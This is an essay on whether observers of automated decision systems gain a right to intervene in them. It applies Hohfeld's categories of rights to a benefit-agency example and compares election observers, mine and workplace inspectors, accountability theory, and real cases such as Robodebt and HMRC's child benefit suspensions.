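# Whether monitoring an automated system gives observers a right to intervene in it

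## Who watches automated systems, and what acting on a problem involves

An automated system is a machine or computer program that makes, or helps make, decisions that would otherwise require a person's judgement. Benefit agencies use such systems to check claims, hospitals to read scans, and factories to reject faulty parts. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the federal directive covers everything from fixed rules to advanced AI. The directive applies whether a system replaces an officer's judgement or only assists it, for example with a score or a summary.

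People monitor automated systems because these systems sometimes fail. A fraud filter may rely on bad data, and a medical model that worked well in its first year may become less accurate as its patients change. Some laws now require monitoring, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee any AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. But a person who notices a fault has not yet stopped it, and may have no say in whether anyone does.

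In an invented case, a public agency pays a monthly benefit to families. Each night a program compares the agency's records with other government data, scores every claim, and suspends payment on those it flags as suspect. The claimant then receives a letter requesting proof of eligibility. One month the program starts to treat a change of address as a sign of fraud, and families who have only moved house lose their payments. Five people could notice: a duty officer at the agency, an internal auditor, an evaluator on contract, a claimant and a journalist.

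### Observers, monitors and operators

All five are observers. An observer is anyone who sees how an automated system behaves, whether or not it is their job. The duty officer, the auditor and the evaluator are also monitors, meaning observers whom someone has assigned the task of watching. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, build assignment into their definition: oversight does not happen by accident, and the people who do it need a designated role, training and a place in the organisation. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and answers for its use, which here is the agency. (EU law stretches the word further. Importers and distributors count as "operators" under the AI Act, in the list of terms kept by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.)

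The duty officer works most closely with the program. She sees suspensions on her screen as they happen, and she can open any file and release a payment. But she sees cases one at a time, so when the program suspends a run of families who have moved house, she notices only that the night is busy. Her console also has a stop control for the whole program, but the agency's rules allow only the head of operations to use it.

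The auditor works months behind, on a sample of closed cases, with the logs and design papers that the duty officer never opens. He can put his findings to the agency's board and ask for a written reply. He cannot touch the program. The evaluator, whose firm the agency hired to test it, works on a copy and can run ten thousand made-up claims through it in an afternoon, so she may be the first to establish that address changes trigger suspensions, and how often. She never sees a real family. Her contract forbids her to publish and leaves her one use for a finding, which is to send it to the agency. (Her nearest relative in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems.)

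The claimant knows her own case better than any of the monitors do, since she knows that she moved two streets away and still qualifies. She can't see her score, the reason for it or how many other families are in the same position. Such secrecy is realistic. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks benefit claims for review, and it has said that some of the criteria must stay confidential, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The claimant can phone, send documents and appeal. The journalist has only what claimants tell him and the documents he can obtain, but he hears from many families and can publish.

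Two recent cases suggest that monitors may not find most of the faults in automated systems. In Australia a largely automated system cancelled the income support of job seekers who persistently missed appointments or other obligations. In April 2022 a change in the law replaced "must" cancel with "may" cancel, so someone now had to consider the person's circumstances first, but nobody changed the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their support unlawfully, and that quality checks at both responsible agencies missed the error because staff assumed that the automation matched the law. Outside lawyers, who were observers with no monitoring role, raised the error in September 2023 while advising the department on a separate issue. The department's Secretary, its most senior official, paused the cancellations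 almost ten months later, in July 2024.

In Britain the early signs came from claimants. Between August and October 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, suspended child benefit for 23,794 people whose flight records suggested that they had left the country. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of them as eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). Some had cancelled a trip; others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border. HMRC was tracking losses prevented and non-compliant claims, but had no direct measure of how claimants fared. It could see that calls had risen eightfold, from 403 in the week of 22 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, while open cases grew fourfold. The audit office opened its investigation after a series of articles in The Detail and the Guardian,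 according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The parallel with the invented agency is imperfect, because HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, made each suspension.

Sometimes the operator cannot see the extent of a fault either. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development wrongly suspended some people's benefits after a law change gave it more paperwork than it could handle, and that it could not say how many people were affected because the information was in individual client files.

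In Australia and in Britain alike, outsiders helped to expose the fault and the operator did the stopping.

### Pause, override, redesign and withdrawal

An intervention is any act that changes what the system does. Gaube and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include flagging a case or escalating a decision to someone else. But a report changes nothing until somebody acts on it, so under the narrower definition the auditor, the evaluator, the claimant and the journalist cannot intervene themselves and can only try to get someone else to do so. Interventions come in four kinds.

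| Intervention | How long it lasts | How easily someone can undo it | Whose judgement it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause: a temporary stop, after which the same system can resume | Until someone restarts the system | Easily, by restarting it | The operator's judgement that the system should be running now |
| Override: replacing one output or decision while the system keeps running | As long as that one decision stands | Usually easily, by deciding the case again | The judgement built into the system, for one case only |
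| Redesign: a lasting change to the system's goals, data, rules or construction | Until the next redesign | With effort, and the decisions made in the meantime remain | That of the people who set the policy and built the system, for every later case |
| Withdrawal: taking the system out of use | Indefinitely | With difficulty, once staff and contracts have moved on | The operator's judgement that the system is worth having |

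HMRC took three of these actions in about four months but never withdrew the scheme. It paused new enquiries at the end of October 2025. By the middle of November it had checked payroll records and reinstated 5,327 payments, in effect a bulk override. In March 2026 it restarted with a redesigned process that checked payroll records first and gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before suspending any payments.

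A pause seems the mildest of the four, but it can also do harm. HMRC found 38% of the suspended claims to be fraudulent or incorrect, so pausing the program earlier would have spared many eligible families but also continued payments to people who weren't entitled to them. The danger with redesign is that it can look like a small technical job. If the duty officer raises the score at which the program suspends a claim, she sets policy for every later family, probably without knowing who they are, whereas releasing one family's payment decides only that case.

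The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" in another sense. In *Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" covers taking a system out of service or disabling it.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish "control" from "oversight", which much writing on AI treats as the same thing. Control is operational and takes place before or while a system runs, such as when someone programs a limit, approves an output or shuts the system down. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and includes audits, appeals, incident reports and liability for harm. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight more often detects them, repairs them, or gives the operator a reason to do better next time.

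In the benefit agency, the stop button and the limits written into the program are part of control, while the auditor's review of closed cases is part of oversight. The distinction matters because, as Manheim and Homewood point out, oversight can prevent a failure only through control. An alarm that goes off when suspensions double can protect families only if somebody can then halt the program.

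Their distinction between oversight and control is not entirely clean. They also describe an "active oversight" in which a person watches in real time and steps in, but by their own test of timing, stepping in is control. They concede that some cases depend on how the system is described. A factory's quality inspector may count as an overseer who corrects the output of an automated line, or as one part of a larger system that includes the line, and they leave that choice to management. The separation between watching and the act that changes the outcome still holds.

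Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reach that separation by asking what a person's presence causes. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without them. A person is a "switch" if the process runs by default and they can prevent, modify or override its output. The duty officer is a switch, since the program suspends payments whether or not she is watching. If every suspension had to wait for her signature, she would be a gate, even if she signed them all unread. Baum and Laux observe that when a switch watches and lets a decision through, the watching makes no causal difference to that decision, although it does mean that a defective one would have met resistance. Timing also limits what a switch can do. The auditor reads files months later and can influence only decisions that the program has yet to make.

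### Being able to, being permitted to, and having authority

Baum and Laux add that an overseer needs capacities, information and authority as well as the right causal position. Gaube and colleagues also list authority, and explain it as having received access or permissions. That definition suits engineers setting up user accounts, but it merges ability, permission and authority, which do not always occur together.

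Whether a person is able to intervene is a question of fact. They are able to if something they can do, with the skill and time they have, would change what the system does. The duty officer is able to stop the program because the control is on her console. Nobody is able to intervene in a process that runs too fast for human reactions, such as fuel injection in a car, an example Manheim and Homewood give.

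Permission concerns what a person may do without breaking a rule or wronging someone. The duty officer may release a single payment but may not press the stop control, although nothing physically prevents her.

Authority is a power to give directions that others have a duty to follow. When the head of operations orders the program off, the technicians have to turn it off and the duty officer has to leave it off. Suppose the agency relaxes its rules and lets the duty officer use the stop control as well. She then has the ability and permission to stop the program but still no authority, so a manager who restarts it a minute later has disobeyed nobody. Permission to pause a system does little for the families if anyone senior can undo the pause at once without having to give her a reason.

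People with high office can lack authority in this sense too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the Australian cancellations, declared them contrary to law, and recommended that the Secretary not resume them until satisfied that the errors were fixed. The department accepted every recommendation, but the agencies were only expected to consider and work towards them. The Secretary did have authority, but only within its terms. After the July 2024 order, a further 45 people lost payments automatically under a neighbouring provision that the Secretary did not pause until September.

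The gap can also hurt the person who watches. Gaube and colleagues warn that bad oversight arrangements create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The duty officer may well be the first person the agency blames for the suspended families, and she is the one with a working stop control that she is not allowed to use. Does watching the system give her, or any of the other four, a right to intervene in it, in any of the four senses that legal theory gives to "a right", and if not, what would?

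## What a right to intervene consists of

The word "right" covers several relations between people, and an argument can easily start with one and end with another. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four: liberties, claims, powers and immunities. Theorists disagree about the details but widely accept his analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005).

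### Liberties, claims, powers and immunities

A person has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it. Hohfeld called this a "privilege". For example, someone who finds a shell on a beach has a liberty to pick it up. The duty officer at the hypothetical benefit agency has a liberty to release a single payment, but not to press the control that stops the whole program.

A person has a claim on someone who owes them a duty, as an employee has a claim on her employer for her wages. The duty officer would have a claim not to be hindered if her managers owed her a duty to leave the stop control unlocked and not to punish her for using it.

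Hohfeld used the example of a shrimp salad to show that a person can have a liberty to do something without a claim against interference. The salad's owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't promise to keep out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who grips the dish so tightly that he can't eat it doesn't wrong him. Similarly, if an agency lets the duty officer press the stop control but also lets her manager padlock it, she has a liberty to press it but no claim against her manager locking it.

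A power is the ability to change one's own or another person's rights or duties. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives the midshipman a new duty. Authority is a power of this kind, and the head of operations uses it when ordering the program shut off. Other powers are much narrower. The claimant can lodge an appeal that the agency then has a duty to decide, but she can't order anyone to stop anything.

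Having a power is also different from being free to use it. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner who has promised one person not to sell to another can still make the sale, but breaks the promise by doing so. Similarly, a head of operations who has promised the board to keep the program running through payment week can still order it shut down. The technicians must obey, even though the order breaks the promise.

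A person has an immunity if someone else has no power to change their rights or duties in some respect. The agency's auditor has an immunity if the head of operations has no power to cancel his access to the logs when his findings become awkward.

Each of the four has an opposite, which is what its holder would have without it, and a correlative, which is what the other party has because the holder has it.

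| Right | Opposite | Correlative |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | A duty not to do the thing | No-claim: the other party has no claim that the holder refrain |
| Claim | No-claim | A duty owed to the holder |
| Power | Disability: the lack of that power | Liability: the other party is open to having their rights or duties changed |
| Immunity | Liability | Disability |

The correlatives matter most in practice because they show what a right imposes on other people. A liberty imposes very little. If the duty officer gains a liberty to press the stop control, her manager loses only the standing to complain that she pressed it. A power imposes more, since it would make the technicians subject to her orders.

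Hohfeld criticized an English judge, Lord Lindley, for inferring a duty on others from a person's liberty. Lindley began with a worker's liberty to earn a living in his own way and concluded that everyone else had a general duty not to prevent him. The conclusion doesn't follow. As Hohfeld pointed out, whether other people ought to have that duty is a question of justice and policy, and it needs a separate argument. People make the same mistake when they reason that because an observer is free to watch a system, its operator must let the observer act on what they see.

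Most everyday rights combine several of the four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of owning a computer, where the owner may use it, others must not use it, the owner can lend or sell it, and nobody else can give it away. A full right to pause the benefit program would have a similar structure. The duty officer would need a liberty to press the control, a claim that nobody lock it, and a power to oblige her colleagues to leave the program off. She would also need an immunity, because otherwise the head of operations could cancel the other three before she pressed the control.

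(Some theorists, Hohfeld among them, hold that only claims are rights in the strictest sense. On that usage a mere liberty to pause a system would not be a right at all.)

### A duty to intervene

A duty to intervene is different from a right to intervene. A person with a liberty to intervene may choose whether to act, unless another rule requires or forbids intervention, while a duty to intervene removes the liberty to leave the system alone.

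A person can have both a duty and a liberty to do the same thing. Hohfeld imagined a landowner who contracts to walk on his own land, and who then has both. But a person can also have a duty without the liberty to do what it requires. Suppose the agency instructs the duty officer to prevent wrongful suspensions but keeps its rule against her using the stop control. On a night when only the stop control would work, she has a duty to prevent the suspensions and a duty not to use it. The instruction also gives her no power, so the technicians have no more reason to obey her than before.

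It also matters whom she owes the duty to. If she owes it to the families, each of them has a claim that she act. If she owes it only to her employer, the families may suffer from her inaction but have no claim against her.

### Election observers

International election observers are monitors with a great deal of access but almost no power. The standard text on their work is the 2005 Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which comes with a code of conduct. According to International IDEA's *The Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* (2005), 55 organisations endorse it. Patrick Merloe, the Declaration's lead drafter, annexed the full text to his testimony before a US government commission (*Statement of Patrick Merloe*, 2006).

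Under the code, observers may question officials inside a polling station. They may point out fraud or irregularities on the spot, unless the law forbids it, as long as they don't obstruct anything. They must follow any lawful instruction from the electoral authorities, and when they answer questions they should not try to direct the election. The code therefore gives observers no power to instruct officials.

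The bluntest version of the rule is in the codes of two bodies that send observers, not in the Declaration. ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, tells its observers that they "must not give instructions or countermand [election officials'] decisions". The European Union's *Code of Conduct for EU Election Observers* has almost the same wording.

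An observer who sees an official slip a bundle of ballots into a box may say so at once, write it down and leave it to the mission to publish, but may not order the official to seal the box. The Declaration sets this limit because elections express a sovereignty that belongs to the people of the country, who ultimately decide whether their election was credible. Likewise, observers should have access to electronic voting technology, but they may not certify it as acceptable.

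Election observers have claims, but these depend on the host country's agreement. The Declaration advises organisations not to send a mission unless the host guarantees access to every stage of the election, freedom to publish findings, and no reprisals against people who help. Organisations endorsed the Declaration, but the governments that hold the elections did not, so it suggests writing the guarantees into a memorandum of understanding with the host. Under the EU code, observers also have no special immunities unless the host country provides them.

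### Mine inspectors and workplace inspectors

American mine inspectors can do what election observers can't. Section 107 of the Mine Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, deals with an inspector who finds an imminent danger. The inspector must determine how far the danger extends and issue an order requiring the mine's operator to get everyone out of that area, apart from certain exempt people. They must stay out until an inspector determines that the danger has gone. (The law calls this a withdrawal order because it withdraws people. For the mine, the effect is closer to a pause.)

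The order must be written and signed, and it must describe the danger in detail. The operator then has 30 days to apply to an independent review commission, which must offer a prompt hearing. Until the commission decides, neither it nor a court may grant temporary relief from the order. If the operator disobeys, the Secretary of Labor can ask a court for an injunction.

The inspector therefore has a power, and the operator has the matching liability. The ban on temporary relief adds a limited immunity, because for a time no court can suspend the inspector's order. The inspector also has a duty, since the statute provides that he "shall" issue the order once he finds an imminent danger, so he may not let the shift finish first.

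An order binds the operator even when the inspector has misjudged the danger. At the Golden Eagle Mine in Colorado, inspectors measured methane above 1.5% in a passage and issued a withdrawal order. In August 1991 the review commission agreed with the judge that there had been no imminent danger, partly because the gas had not reached an explosive level, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-238-R*. Under section 107, though, an order stays in force until someone entitled to end it does so. If an order bound operators only when the inspector was right, they could ignore any order they sincerely believed to be wrong.

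An inspector with a gas meter can clear a tunnel when the danger is imminent. If he uses the same meter to find conditions that existing technology can't correct and that may become an imminent danger but aren't one yet, he can only give notice and send his findings to the Secretary. The Secretary then investigates, holds a public hearing if an interested party asks for one, and decides whether to order people out.

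Inspectors of ordinary workplaces can report an imminent danger but cannot order the work to stop. Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* sets out in full, covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the usual enforcement procedures could remove them. It lets federal district courts stop such work, but only when the Secretary of Labor petitions them. An inspector who finds such a danger must tell the workers and the employer about it, and that he is recommending that the Secretary seek relief.

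The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Field Operations Manual* tells inspectors that the agency "has no authority to order the closing of a worksite" or to order workers to leave one. The inspector first asks the employer to remove the workers. If the employer refuses and the danger is immediate, the inspector consults the area director and needs permission even to post a notice of the alleged danger. The area director and the regional administrator then decide whether to involve the Labor Department's lawyers and seek a temporary restraining order. An order granted without notice to the employer lasts at most five days.

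The workers, unlike the inspector, may refuse to work in the danger area. The manual directs him to tell them so, and to tell them that the Act protects them from discrimination. Stop-work authority goes further by letting a worker halt a job for everyone. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to go to court, section 13 allows any employee who may be injured as a result, or that employee's representative, to sue to compel the Secretary to do so. The inspector who found the danger does not have this power, which Congress gave to employees and their representatives whether or not they had inspected anything.

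### The same inspectors under different rules

Both kinds of inspector enter a site, find a danger that could soon kill somebody, and write it down. One can then order the operator to clear the area, while the other has to ask for help. This suggests that the power comes from the statute, not the inspection.

Taken alone, the comparison is weaker than it looks because mines are unusual workplaces. In the decade before 1910, coal mining killed more than 2,000 people a year in the United States, and Congress wrote the 1952 law on coal mines mainly to prevent major disasters, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*. Congress may have thought that monitoring a mine was different from monitoring other workplaces.

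The history of the coal-mine inspectors is a better test, because their rights changed while the job of inspection stayed much the same. A 1941 law allowed federal inspectors into coal mines "to obtain information", in MSHA's words. *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* (Forbes, 1954) notes that they could not make anyone comply with their recommendations. In 1946, while the government was in possession of the country's bituminous coal and lignite mines, federal inspectors gained temporary authority to close any of them that they found imminently dangerous. They lost it when government control ended on 30 June 1947, according to *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-60* (Westfield, 1961). Another law that year had them notify operators and state agencies of violations, but it contained no enforcement provisions and its standards lapsed after a year. In 1952 Congress gave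 them the power to issue withdrawal orders for imminent danger.

A mine inspector who found the same gas in the same tunnel would have had different powers in different years. In 1945 he could only have recommended that the men come out. In 1946 he could have closed the mine, in 1948 he could again only have made a recommendation, and by 1953 he could have issued an order. The power inspectors had in 1946 lasted only as long as the government itself controlled the mines.

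Under section 107, an official can order people out of a mine only "upon any inspection or investigation", so inspection is necessary for that power. It isn't sufficient, because a miner who reads the same meter a minute before the official does can't order anyone out under that section.

The contrast also does not show which arrangement is better. The mine inspector can act in time but may shut down a safe tunnel, as at Golden Eagle, while the workplace inspector's chain of approvals guards against that error but takes longer. Mining deaths fell sharply under the 1977 Act, according to MSHA, but this is weak evidence about the effect of withdrawal orders. The Act also required more inspections, compulsory training and mine rescue teams, and inspectors of underground coal mines had been issuing withdrawal orders since the 1950s.

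### Whether a moral right could still follow from watching

All of this evidence concerns legal rights, which derive from a society's laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these from moral rights, which derive from moral reasons. Someone could therefore accept the evidence and still object that Congress may have been wrong in 1941, and that an inspector who could see the gas may have had a moral right to clear the tunnel, even though no statute recognised it.

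The objection is correct that no list of statutes can disprove a moral right. But Hohfeld's distinctions apply to moral rights as well as legal ones, and the Cambridge University Press book *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* begins its account of both with his scheme. Anyone who believes that watching creates a moral right therefore has to say which of Hohfeld's four kinds of right it creates.

Suppose a hacker breaks into the benefit agency's network and reads the program's logs every night for two years. He has watched the program more closely than the duty officer could. If watching alone created a moral power, the technicians would have a duty to obey him, which is absurd. A moral claim is hardly more plausible, since the agency would then have a duty not to lock him out.

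A moral liberty is harder to dismiss. If the hacker sees that the program is about to cut off thousands of families who have only moved house, he may well do nothing wrong by warning them, and he may even have a duty to. The warning is justified because the families are about to lose money they need and he is in a position to tell them. Someone who heard about the fault from a friend and never saw a log would have the same reason, so the justification doesn't come from watching.

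The 2005 Declaration argues in the opposite direction, deriving a right to monitor an election from a stake in it. It holds that parties and candidates should be allowed to monitor an election because they have rights to stand in it, and that citizens may monitor it because they have a right to take part in public affairs.

A defender of the moral right can reply that the hacker is an unfair example because he has no legitimate reason to be there, whereas the agency chose the duty officer, trained her and told her to watch. That difference is real, but the reply relies on the responsibilities her assignment gives her, or on what she has learned by doing the job. Arguments from responsibility and knowledge need premises beyond the fact that she is watching.

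## Accountability: demanding an explanation and imposing consequences

One argument for letting observers intervene is that an automated system can't answer for what it does, so somebody has to hold its operator to account. The people who watch the system seem well placed to do this, but whether that gives them a right to intervene depends on what holding someone to account involves.

### From explanation to consequences

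In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the official or organisation whose conduct is in question, and the forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a manager, a parliament, a court or an audit office.

The actor must first tell the forum what they did and, especially when something has gone wrong, explain and justify it. The forum can then question the actor if the information looks inadequate or the conduct looks illegitimate. It may pass judgement, for example by approving the accounts or condemning a policy. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a minister's resignation. Some forums can also use a veto to block or amend the actor's decision.

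Bovens holds that accountability requires at least the possibility of consequences, because otherwise the actor is only providing information, though some scholars think reporting and debate are enough. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without formal power to punish anyone, and because forums often approve of an actor's conduct and may even reward it. Sometimes the consequences come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the head of the agency. A later account, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, sets out much the same steps.

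In 1999, the political scientist Andreas Schedler made a simpler division, between answerability and enforcement, which Ackerman (2004) quotes in *Accountability & Society*. Answerability is the obligation of officials to tell others what they are doing and to explain it. Enforcement is the capacity to impose sanctions on officials who have violated their public duties. In Hohfeld's terms, answerability gives the forum a claim to an explanation, while formal enforcement requires a power.

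### Where a mere observer drops out

A mere observer can't hold an operator to account even at the first step, because the operator has no duty to explain anything to them. The journalist in the benefit-agency example is at liberty to ask why families who move house lose their payments, but the agency has no duty to reply. He can judge the agency harshly, as anybody can, but watching it doesn't give him a right to an answer or a power to penalise it.

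The auditor gets further if the agency's rules oblige its board to answer his findings in writing. He then has a claim to an explanation, but if the explanation is feeble he can only say so. The claimant's position is stronger in one way and narrower in another. When she appeals, the agency must justify its decision to someone who can reverse it, but only her own suspension is at issue. She gets this right from being the person whose payment stopped, and she would have it even if she had never noticed a pattern in the program's behaviour. (What entitles anyone to act as a forum is a separate question, about legitimacy.)

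A defender of the observer might argue that accountability itself confers authority. Richard Mulgan, whom Ackerman also quotes, holds that people who call for an account assert "rights of superior authority" over those who must give it. If holding someone to account implies authority over them, then observers who hold operators to account would have authority over those operators.

This argument fails whether or not Mulgan is right. If he is, someone who demands an explanation without having authority isn't yet holding anyone to account, so observers would need to have authority already rather than acquire it by asking. Ackerman thinks Mulgan is wrong, because people can hold their equals to account. One legislator can hold another to account over a vote, and an ombudsman can do the same to a government department. But if Ackerman is right, holding someone to account doesn't imply authority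 over them.

Even a forum that can impose severe sanctions may be unable to intervene in the system. A parliament can force a minister out of office, for example, and the benefit program may still run that night. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, since orders, budgets and laws can direct an organisation without requiring anyone to explain anything. A forum with a veto can stop a decision as well as condemn it, but few of the people who watch automated systems have one.

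Bovens holds that actors account for their conduct afterwards, although an actor who expects a bad judgement may change course in advance. Ackerman argues that a forum can also demand an account before or during an action. American agencies, for example, must explain and justify new regulations before these take effect, and defend them in court if civil society groups challenge them. Under such a rule, the benefit agency would have to defend its treatment of address changes before the program suspended anybody. A claimants' group could start the process, but it would still need the court to stop the agency.

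### Why seeing a system is not the same as governing it

*The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (Fox, 2007) questions whether accountability will follow if enough people can see what a system does, as much of the case for monitoring assumes. Fox separates "soft" accountability, in which an organisation must answer for its actions, from "hard" accountability, in which someone can also impose sanctions or demand compensation. He also separates "clear" transparency, which gives reliable information about how an institution performs and who is responsible, from "opaque" transparency, which reveals little about how it actually behaves.

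Clear transparency can help to produce answers, but often no sanctions follow. Fox says that transparency works through shame, and people who feel none may not mind being exposed. His argument is largely conceptual, so it shows that answers can come without sanctions but not how often this happens.

Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, apply a similar criticism to algorithms. Two of the ten limits of transparency they describe matter most here. First, seeing a system's parts doesn't guarantee understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015, engineers with full access to the design could not say precisely where the fault lay. Second, machine-learning systems change as they take in new data, so an inspection may describe a version that no longer exists.

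The other limit is that transparency can be "disconnected from power". Ananny and Crawford warn that if a harmful practice continues after everyone has seen it, the public may become more cynical. They suggest examining the whole arrangement of software, staff, rules and institutions instead of only the code.

These limits are independent. The evaluator who runs ten thousand made-up claims through the benefit program may understand the fault perfectly and still be unable to make the agency fix it, while the head of operations can switch the program off without understanding the fault at all. Better tools for inspecting the program would help the head of operations decide well, but they would give the evaluator no more power over the agency.

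### What observers have achieved without authority

Sometimes observation alone changes a system. The best-known example is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial software that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The auditors had no power over the companies, but they named them and published the error rates.

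In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then tested newer versions of the three audited products, along with products from Amazon and Kairos that the first audit had left out. The products are now old, but the comparison is still one of the clearest measurements of what a public audit can do.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women in the first audit | Error rate in the follow-up |
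|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved, mostly on the group their products had served worst. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit left out, did worse in the follow-up than any of the three. This suggests that the audit made a difference and that the whole industry wasn't already improving at the same rate. It isn't proof, because nobody had run the same test on Amazon's and Kairos's products in the first round. IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, and the auditors had no way to make the company improve it further.

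Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

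The student investigators couldn't establish whether the employers without a posted audit, about 95% of the total, were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and it gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might not use such a tool at all. The investigators called this "null compliance", because they couldn't tell from a missing report whether an employer had complied. The city could fine employers that broke the law, but the students could only look for audits, and no employer had a duty to tell them why it hadn't posted one.

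Both audits relied on outsiders to collect evidence. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, often produce plenty of evidence themselves by logging each step. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) asked whether public documents about agents also describe how anyone could stop, check or challenge their actions. They examined 63 items published since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each item, one researcher recorded whether a function was clearly present, partly described, unclear or absent.

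| Function | Clearly present, out of 63 | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery or undoing the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 | 28 |

The only clear route for a challenge came from a general framework for designing AI that people can contest. Descriptions of working agents lacked a clear route, both in research papers and in the other documents.

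The contrast is probably smaller than it looks in the first column. Shi and DiFranzo included only items that described at least one mechanism connecting an agent to the outside world, which made tools and traces likely to appear. The criteria were also stricter for the later rows. A review counted as a clear checkpoint only if it came before a consequential action, and a general promise of a "human in the loop" usually counted as partial. No second researcher coded the items independently. The counts describe published documents, so companies may have undisclosed controls.

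The most useful part of the study is its distinction between traces and accountability evidence, which doesn't depend on the counts. Shi and DiFranzo define a trace as a record of an event. Accountability evidence connects the event to the authority and policy behind it, the change that mattered and whoever was responsible, and it feeds into a procedure through which people can question the action and alter its consequences. Suppose an airline's automated agent cancels a booking for two passengers because one of them asked it to. Even if the log contains every command the agent sent, the other passenger can't use it if nobody tells her about it, if it doesn't record why the first passenger's request was enough, or if no one at the airline is responsible for reviewing her complaint.

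More logging therefore doesn't necessarily bring more accountability, and it can do harm. Detailed logs may expose workers' activity and customers' private data to people who don't need to see them. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that a company can cite a full record to reassure people while leaving them to discover and prove its errors after the damage is done.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme answered to a forum with real power, but it still ran for years after members of that forum had found its method unlawful. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, compared the earnings that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's earnings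 for each fortnight.

This method produced false debts because benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and correctly report no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight for six months, and Centrelink asks for money back.

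The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way did not accord with the law. That department was responsible for the policy and the legislation, but a different department ran the scheme. When many people handle a policy, outsiders struggle to work out who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands".

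People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat as a member, decided that averaged income alone could not prove that a person owed money. He and other members reached the same conclusion in further cases. For each of those debts the tribunal met every condition in Bovens's model, because the department had to justify its decision and the member could question it and set the debt aside.

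But the member could decide only the individual case. A first-tier decision set no precedent, and the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not normally publish its reasons. The department could have appealed to the second tier, where a ruling would have been public and harder to ignore, but it let the decisions stand. It could therefore drop one person's debt and keep using the same method against everyone else.

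The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's decision. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion that averaging alone could not support a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Later that month it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a former student, was invalid.

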